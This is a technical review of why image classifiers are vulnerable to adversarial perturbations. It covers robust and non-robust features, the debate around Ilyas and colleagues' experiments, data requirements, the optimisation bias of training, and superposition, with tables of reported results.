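*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d values follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

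A single weak value is nearly useless for predicting y, but averaging all d of them cancels most of the noise. The average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak value's mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the average almost always wrong.

| Quantity | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
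|---|---|---|
| Mean of a weak value, η | 0.054 | 0.0077 |
| Accuracy of one weak value | 52.2% | 50.3% |
| Accuracy of the average | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy of the average after the attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ℓ∞ size of the attack, 2η | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| ℓ2 size of the attack, 2η√d | 6 | 6 |

The ℓ∞ budget shrinks like 1/√d, while the ℓ2 length of the same change stays at 6.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces a trade-off here between accuracy and robustness. If its error rate on unaltered inputs is e, its accuracy under this ℓ∞ attack is at most 19e, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs is at most 19% robust. This is because an attacked input with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 looks exactly like an unaltered input with y = −1 whose x₁ is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, and it can exceed 95% accuracy only by relying on the weak values. More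 training data would not remove the trade-off. Adversarial training leads a linear classifier to use x₁ alone, which gives 95% accuracy both on unaltered inputs and under any attack with an ℓ∞ budget below 1.

In ℓ2, however, x₁ is the fragile feature. A budget of 2 is enough to change x₁ from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is always wrong. The same budget spread over the weak values lowers their average by 2/√d. The average is then still centered one standard deviation on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses it is right 84% of the time.

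### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels of ±1:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0.
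- It is robustly useful if the average of the smallest value of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is at least some γ > 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is useful on ordinary data but this worst-case average is negative.

The definition of a robust feature includes the allowed perturbations, so a feature can be robust in one norm and non-robust in the other, as x₁ is.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so the group used trained networks to select them. To build a "robust" dataset, they took an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in its last hidden layer for each training image x. They then started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values, and gave the result the label of x. Features that the robust network uses should now match the label, while any others come from the random starting image and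 should be unrelated to it. A "non-robust" dataset came from the same procedure with an ordinary network. The group then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with ℓ2 attacks:

| Training | No attack | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
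| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the images were changed. This is evidence that the training method is not the only cause of vulnerability, though the network's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5 is less than a third of what adversarial training achieves.

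The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used adversarial examples as training data. The researchers perturbed each training image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. They chose the wrong label at random in one version, and in the other always used the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every image labelled "cat" showed a bird. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the true labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, using a budget of 3.

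| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new networks could not have learned from them to recognise real cats. The second version is stronger evidence, because anything a network learns from the visible content leads it to the wrong answer. The CIFAR-10 network still gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the group made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network learned from the visible content, giving the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

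On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network reverses them in others. This explanation covers the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. To check the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class dataset made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from this dataset. Five designs are a small sample, though, and designs that resemble a ResNet-50 might both learn more from the dataset and be fooled more often for other reasons.

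### A mismatch between the data and the norm

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem in which each class follows a bell curve around its own mean. In an example with two values, the first has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Using either value alone gives the correct class 97.7% of the time, because its means lie two standard deviations from the midpoint. Using both raises this to 99.8%.

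The most accurate classifier weights each value by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 40. The distance from a class mean to the decision boundary is then only 0.20 in ℓ2 and 0.18 in ℓ∞. A classifier that used only the first value would have a distance of 1 in both norms. The second value varies so little that a change of 0.2 is large relative to the data, but it counts the same toward an attacker's limit as a change of 0.2 in the first value.

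For ℓ2 attacks, the paper proves that vulnerability is lowest, for a given total variance, when the variance is equal in every direction. The data then have the same round shape as the attacker's ball. For small budgets, adversarial training acts as if each variance s were

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. At λ = 20, this raises the first variance from 0.25 to 0.34 and the second from 0.0025 to 0.0625. The weights become 2.9 and 1.6. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary rises to 0.92, and accuracy on unaltered data falls to 98.2%.

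*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) extends this kind of analysis to other norms. If the variance is equal in every direction, the same classifier is best for every ℓ2 budget, so an ℓ2 attacker forces no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can cancel every value whose class mean is below ε, so the best robust classifier ignores those values, even though they would improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues' weak values are an example, since each has a mean of η and the attacker's budget is 2η.

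*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best robust classifiers for similar data in both norms and finds that the trade-off grows when some classes are more common than others.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiments, with replies from Ilyas's group. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without touching any pattern that other networks use. For a true label y and a wrong label t, his attack on a network f minimises

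loss(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes f to predict the wrong label, and the second keeps the predictions of ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, correct. He compared this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual one, which takes many gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the size limit after each. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks.

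| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | New training: true label | New training: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled adversarial examples gave each label to unaltered test images. Nakkiran's perturbations almost never transferred, and a network trained on them learned only the visible content. So at least two kinds of adversarial example exist within the same limit on perturbation size, and which kind an attacker finds depends on the method.

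He also built a problem with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 45% of the range from black to white. But after a network had memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of about one grey level flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so overfitting clearly caused the fragility here.

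Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing flaws in networks will not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since a new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that failed to transfer.

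That is a fair defence of the narrower claim. Their argument that networks prefer the non-robust features when the two kinds conflict is weaker. Their own result supports it, with 43.7% accuracy on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with PGD, accuracy was higher on the shifted labels, at 40.4% against 23.7%. His ℓ2 experiment favoured the true labels by a small margin. The norm might explain the difference, but the comparison can't show whether it does, because his ℓ2 budget of 2.5 is five times the usual one and a ball of that radius contains the whole 8/255 cube.

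Another comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the random-label dataset. A perturbation towards "cat" may add a faint trace of visible cat features, which a new network could learn because the rest of the image no longer predicts the label. Goh tested this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained only on these features reached 23.5% accuracy using the random-label dataset but 6.8%, below chance, using the next-class one. Some of the original experiment's 63.3% accuracy with the random-label dataset may therefore come from robust features, but its 43.7% with the next-class dataset probably doesn't.

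Goh also found a gap in the definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) showed that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one gives a combination that counts as useful and non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues agreed but pointed out that such combinations could not produce the next-class result, because the perturbation would reverse only the useless part and a new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class.

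Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly without any perturbations, from unaltered images that all have wrong labels. If a first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the mistake shows that it associates green with frogs. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their new networks learn in much the same way, by picking up the first network's features from its labels, but argued that this works only if those features are good.

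### How many adversarial examples use real features?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind of adversarial perturbation is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. They counted a perturbation as using features of the data if it changed the average output of these four networks about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would, and as a bug if the average output barely changed.

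On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations at small budgets exploited bugs, or quirks of the network. At larger budgets, most used non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data, so reversing a real pattern seems to take a larger change than exploiting a quirk. Adversarially trained networks resisted the bugs well, and an attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 to manipulate the features these networks rely on.

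The two kinds also differ in how often they still fool the network after small changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues applied slight rotations, crops and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples at 16/255 kept the wrong label. Only 4% of those made by Nakkiran's method did, and 86% went back to the correct label.

This measure uses transfer between networks as evidence that a pattern comes from the data. But networks of the same design could share a weakness for other reasons, such as superposition, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers as a rival explanation. The count of "real" features may therefore be too high.

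Results for the "robust" dataset have replicated less well than those for the relabelled ones. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on the "robust" dataset had 2.0% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They conclude that the dataset still contains non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 21.9% in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. Part of the drop comes from the harsher test, since the 8/255 cube reaches much further than that ball.

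Two other papers look for non-robust features outside the usual experiments. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. Such errors are to be expected, since these features predict the label only on average.

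### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern can predict labels without capturing anything important about an image. They trained networks on the "robust" and "non-robust" datasets using ordinary training with labels and three methods without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and diffusion, which removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal values to measure how much those values revealed about the class.

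Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratios for non-robust features were 0.65 with labels and 0.14 with diffusion, while those for robust features were 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

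They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. The results support that conclusion better than the claim that the features are not real. In the non-robust dataset, the visible content comes from a random image and only a faint pattern matches the label. A network trained without labels can fill in patches or remove noise well without that pattern, so its training does little to preserve it. The pattern still predicts the labels of new photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues meant by useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, suggests that people may miss it simply because their visual acuity is limited or because they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image.

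The poor transfer between training methods is a stronger objection because it shows that the data alone don't determine which fragile patterns a network learns. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for this when they wrote that there might be features that only certain network designs can learn.

Li and colleagues also retested the "robust" dataset with AutoAttack, a set of strong standard attacks. Against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, networks trained on the dataset with labels had a robust accuracy of 18.9% if it came from a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 14.1% if it came from one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained on it with contrastive learning had a robust accuracy as low as 0.2% against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 4/255.

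### Too little data

Even where a robust classifier exists, learning it may take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes centred at θ and −θ, where θ has d entries of typical size 1. Each input value has random noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to classify new ones with 99% accuracy. Against ℓ∞ attacks of size ε, averaging the examples works with on the order of ε²√d of them, and no learning method can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d.

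The averaging rule shows where √d comes from. Flip the sign of the examples from the negative class and average all n of them to get weights ŵ. These equal θ plus noise of size σ/√n, so a typical entry has size r = √(1 + σ²/n). The score of a typical input is about d. If the entries of θ follow a bell curve, the attacker can lower the score by

0.8 · ε · d · r in ℓ∞, or ε · √d · r in ℓ2

Averaging more examples brings r down towards 1. In ℓ∞ the attack and the score both grow like d, so for a fixed ε the learner has to keep r below a fixed limit. Since σ² grows like √d, n must grow like √d too.

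Schmidt and colleagues left ℓ2 for later work, but the second expression gives the answer for this rule. A fixed ℓ2 budget becomes harmless as d grows, because the attack grows like √d and the score like d. If the budget grows with √d, the gap returns. With σ = 0.6 · d^(1/4), 99% robust accuracy takes about this many examples:

| Attack | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | 11 | 40 |
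| ℓ2, ε = 0.5√d | 18 | 68 |
| ℓ2, ε fixed at 27.7 | 18 | 3 |

Whether robust learning needs more data as the dimension grows therefore depends on how the ℓ2 budget scales with it. Dan and colleagues later proved tight bounds for this kind of data in every norm (*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, 2020).

The gap also depends on the data. In a second problem, Schmidt and colleagues made every input value either −1 or +1. Rounding each value to the nearer one undoes any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. Rounding fails in ℓ2 once the budget exceeds 1, because an attacker can then push single values past the threshold. On MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for ℓ∞ robustness, but the layer made no significant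 difference on CIFAR-10.

Photographs do show signs of a data shortage. Under ℓ∞ attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the same paper correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, used a network's predictions as their labels, and improved on the best ℓ∞ robust accuracy of the time by over 5 points. They also proved that unlabelled examples close the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' model, which means the extra examples needed there don't have to be labelled.

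Training on generated images improves robustness in both norms. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used images from a diffusion model to raise the best CIFAR-10 robust accuracy by 4.6 points to 70.7% at ℓ∞ 8/255, and by 4.4 points to 84.9% at ℓ2 0.5. The similar gains suggest that the shortage of training data is not specific to ℓ∞.

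More data has limits as a remedy, however. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that it can even widen the gap between robust and standard models. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used generated images to train networks whose robustness can be proved. Adding either one million or ten million of these images removed most of the difference between training and test accuracy. Yet the best network was provably correct on only 41.8% of test images at ℓ∞ 8/255. These networks did almost as badly on their training images as on new ones, so a shortage of examples can't be the main limit on their accuracy.

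## Does the cause lie in what training leaves inside the network?

Much of the vulnerability remains when networks are trained on more images, and ordinary training does not find a robust classifier even when one exists. Several researchers have therefore studied which solutions training favours. Some examine where training puts the decision boundary, and others examine how it fits what the network has learned into a limited number of internal values.

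### The margin that gradient descent maximises

Suppose a linear classifier can separate two classes of training images perfectly. Many weight vectors w do this, and they differ in margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training image. Under the usual logistic loss, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss after every image is on the correct side, because making w longer increases the scores. The images with the smallest scores contribute nearly all the remaining loss, so they determine the direction in which w grows. In the limit, w points in the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin.

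If we rescale w so that the nearest image has a score of 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 and 1/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞. Gradient descent therefore finds the separating weights with the smallest ‖w‖₂, which we call u. The separating weights with the smallest ‖w‖₁, which we call v, have the largest ℓ∞ margin.

How much ℓ∞ margin does gradient descent give up? Since u is the shortest separating vector, moving from u towards v cannot shorten it, which means u·v ≥ ‖u‖₂². The dot product u·v is also at most ‖v‖₁ · ‖u‖∞. Together these give

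(best ℓ∞ margin) / (ℓ∞ margin of u) = ‖u‖₁ / ‖v‖₁ ≤ ‖u‖₁ · ‖u‖∞ / ‖u‖₂² ≤ (1 + √d)/2

The loss is at most a factor of about 28 for CIFAR-10 and 194 for ImageNet, and some datasets reach it. Take two CIFAR-sized images that differ from mid-grey in opposite directions, by 0.4 in the first pixel value and by 0.0071 (1.8 grey levels) in each of the other 3,071. Gradient descent uses all the values in proportion to these differences, while the classifier with the best ℓ∞ margin uses only the first value:

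| Classifier | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| Found by gradient descent | 0.56 | 3.6/255 |
| First pixel value only | 0.40 | 102/255 |

At the usual budgets of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, the gradient-descent classifier withstands every ℓ2 attack but fails under ℓ∞ attack, while the one-value classifier does the reverse.

A different training method would favour a different norm. With small steps, coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends towards the smallest ‖w‖₁ and so the largest ℓ∞ margin. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) is about this connection between the optimiser and robustness.

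The argument is exact only for linear classifiers. A similar result holds for many deep networks, but the margin in that result is the score relative to the size of the network's parameters. This margin can be large even when the boundary is close to the images, so it doesn't guarantee robustness in either norm.

### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

Vardi and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some datasets, gradient-based training of a two-layer ReLU network leads to a network vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, even though another network of the same kind would be robust. Frei and colleagues (2023) extended the result to data in clusters.

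*Feature Averaging* (2024) offers a mechanism. In its setting, the weights of each hidden unit tend towards a weighted average of the useful features, although separate units could detect each feature. A simple case shows how averaging reduces robustness. Suppose the data form k clusters, half of them in each class, with centres of length √d at right angles to each other. A network can take the input's dot product with the sum of each class's centres and compare the two results. At a cluster centre the results differ by d, but the combined weights have length √(kd), so the decision boundary is only √(d/k) away. Another network can use one unit per cluster, which outputs zero until the input's dot product with that cluster's centre exceeds half its value at the centre. At a cluster centre, this network withstands any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than √d/2. With 100 clusters, averaging brings the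 boundary five times closer.

Both kinds of network classify the clusters correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the robust one. But the perturbations are not very small. For 100 clusters, the averaging network's boundary is a tenth of the input's length away, which for a typical CIFAR-10 image is well beyond the usual ℓ2 budget. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) similarly objects that the attacks in Frei and colleagues' theorem are about as strong as the signal that separates the classes. The proofs also need training points or cluster centres that are nearly at right angles to each other, as *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out. Photographs don't meet this condition, since most of them share a good deal of structure.

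### Directions that training learns slowly

Haldar and colleagues think training would produce a fairly robust boundary if it ran to completion. Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The beak distinguishes the rest. A classifier that gives the beak too little weight can still label all its training examples correctly but leave some of them very close to the boundary.

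They call high-variance directions such as wing length "on-manifold" and low-variance ones "off-manifold". (A manifold here is the thin, curved region of input space that the data occupy.) Gradient descent uses one step size for every direction. The step has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, which is the high-variance one, and this makes progress along flatter directions slow. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the paper's convergence bounds are:

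- on-manifold: a number of steps that does not depend on the variances
- off-manifold: a number of steps proportional to (σ∥/σ⊥)², where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the standard deviations on and off the manifold

If wing length has a hundred times the standard deviation of the other feature, the slow direction takes about 10,000 times as many steps as the fast one. This matters only if the classes overlap on the manifold, because otherwise the fast direction is enough to separate them. If they overlap slightly, the loss quickly becomes small and training looks finished while the boundary is still badly placed.

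The theorem measures a feature's scale by its spread within each class, so the theorem's bound becomes infinite for a yes-or-no feature such as a beak. But the curvature of the loss also depends on the gap between the classes, so such a feature is slow to learn only if that gap is also small.

Haldar and colleagues' explanation is nearly the opposite of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. Tanay and Griffin describe overfitted classifiers that put too much weight on low-variance directions, while Haldar and colleagues describe classifiers that put too little weight on them because training is unfinished. Haldar and colleagues therefore recommend the opposite remedy, which is to train longer or use a second-order optimiser. Such an optimiser divides each step by an estimate of the curvature, so it takes larger steps in flat directions.

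They tested both on convolutional networks with unperturbed training images. The loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but accuracy under PGD attack kept rising for hundreds more passes. After 1,000 passes with a second-order method called KFAC, this accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on a similar set of clothing pictures, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. An earlier paper had reported 3.5% for ordinary training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with the standard first-order optimiser Adam gave about 60% at 8/255, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training in the literature.

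There is good reason to doubt the last figure, which would mean that long training alone beats an early form of adversarial training. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and long training makes that gradient extremely small by making the scores larger and larger. When the correct label leads by a score of m, the gradient shrinks roughly like e^(−m). 32-bit arithmetic begins to lose part of the gradient once m passes about 17, and loses all of it at around 100. The attack then fails even if an adversarial example is nearby, much as the first attacks on small networks failed in Biggio and colleagues' experiments. AutoAttack includes an attack on the difference between two scores, which would avoid this problem, but these experiments used only PGD. The rise in robustness may be partly real, since margins do grow with training, but its size is uncertain.

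Longer training did not improve networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance over a batch of images. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to training, which tends to make such networks give all training examples the same margin, not necessarily the largest possible one. The journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026), keeps the main claims but treats the batch normalisation result as secondary.

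The theory also suggests why adversarial training might help. Perturbing the images adds variance in every direction. The increase is proportionally larger in the low-variance directions, so training along them speeds up.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network's layers hold a limited number of values, and it may be useful to represent more features than that. Superposition is the name for doing so with directions that overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features and a layer with two values. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, at 120 degrees to the others. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the sum of the three arrows multiplied by these strengths. To read off a feature, the next layer takes the dot product with that feature's arrow. Two different arrows have a dot product of −½, so the reading for feature 1 is

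a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the layer recovers all three features from two values without error. This works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

An attacker can break that condition. Raising a₂ and a₃ by 0.5 each lowers the reading for feature 1 from 1 to 0.5 without changing feature 1. The size of the effect depends on the norm. The reading has weights (1, −½, −½), so a perturbation of length 1 can change it by up to √1.5 ≈ 1.22 in ℓ2 and up to 2 in ℓ∞. Without overlap, both maximums would be 1.

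The difference grows as more features share the space. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the ℓ2 figure is √(100/20) ≈ 2.2. The ℓ∞ figure is about 21 if all the overlaps are equally large, because 99 overlaps of about 0.2 add up. Superposition should therefore do far more damage under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks, at least when the attacker perturbs features directly. In a real network the attacker perturbs pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the features may change the comparison.

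### Superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first measured the effect of superposition on adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress sparse features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. They computed the most damaging ℓ2 attack on each feature and used the worst of these to measure the network's vulnerability. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

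This evidence is weaker than it looks, because sparser data might affect vulnerability in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire, adds a test in the other direction, measuring how adversarial training changes superposition. They trained a model with 100 features and 20 hidden units on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs, using ℓ2 attacks a tenth as long as the average input. It stored fewer features per dimension than an ordinary model did at the same sparsity. In the example they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half that of the ordinary model.

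Robustness depended on more than the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, where each feature overlaps with only one other. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the arrangement of features in a toy network. The network receives several pieces of evidence for each of k classes, passes them all through a linear layer with only m values, and has to name the class with the largest total. Because simple sums determine the correct answer, the researchers could recompute it after each attack and count only real errors.

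If the first layer has weights W and the last layer reads classes i and j with the vectors wᵢ and wⱼ, the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning i into j is proportional to

Wᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ)

An attacker therefore changes the evidence for a third class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two classes' directions. The perturbations PGD found closely matched this prediction. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

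These figures are less informative than they seem, because in a linear network the formula above and PGD would agree with or without superposition. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. The controls are more persuasive. When the layer had as many values as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget tried. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as k rose.

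The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on data with different correlations between the classes. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations placed all the classes in a fixed circular order, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred. The rotation doesn't affect the attack because it leaves every overlap unchanged. On this view, two networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share weaknesses because the correlations in the two halves are alike.

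### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in an image classifier, so researchers can't count them or set their overlap directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They applied the autoencoders to four versions of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier. One was trained ordinarily, and the other three were trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of directions per image, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer values of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition.

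They could not think of another cause, but the account of non-robust features offers one. A robust network ignores many faint patterns, so it has fewer features to represent, which makes an autoencoder's task easier. Superposition would then fall because the network became robust, and would not have caused the original weakness.

They also counted how many dictionary directions were active. In the network's last stage, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for fast gradient sign examples and 351 for PGD examples. The higher PGD count is consistent with an attack that pushes many overlapping features at once, but also with any attack that drives the layer into unusual states absent from the autoencoder's training data.

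Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, on four image collections. They inserted a narrow layer of m values just before the final scores. For each attack they compared how the perturbation pushed the score of every class with what the overlaps between the class directions predicted, leaving out the original class and the target. With ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255, the correlations were:

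| Values in the narrow layer, as a share of the classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

At the top of the CIFAR-10 column, the network computes ten scores from two numbers. Any attack that raises "car" and lowers "truck" then has to move the other eight scores in a nearly fixed way, so we should expect a high correlation. The narrow layer also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. The experiment shows what form an attack takes when classes have to share dimensions, but it does not measure how much smaller this sharing lets the perturbation be.

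In a version without the narrow layer, which is closer to ordinary practice, the group strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the network use fewer of its available dimensions. The correlation rose from 0.14, when 29 dimensions carried most of the variance, to 0.79, when 6 did. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* also finds that compressible networks can have a few highly sensitive directions, which attackers can exploit.

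But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and an ordinary network's final layer has enough dimensions to give each class its own perpendicular direction. These networks are still easy to fool, so overlap between the class directions can't be the main reason. Any superposition that matters would have to be in earlier layers, where the evidence is indirect. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, and the toy models support that claim well. They add that other causes may dominate in networks with spare capacity.

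### Looking at only part of a feature

Gao and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which a classifier uses only a small part of the difference between two classes. In their main example, each input is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_d·a_d

where every zᵢ is +1 or −1 and the aᵢ are fixed random vectors of length about √d. The label is the last sign, z_d. With high probability, the closest two inputs with different labels are still a distance of order √d apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest of all 2^d possible inputs can withstand ℓ2 perturbations of that order.

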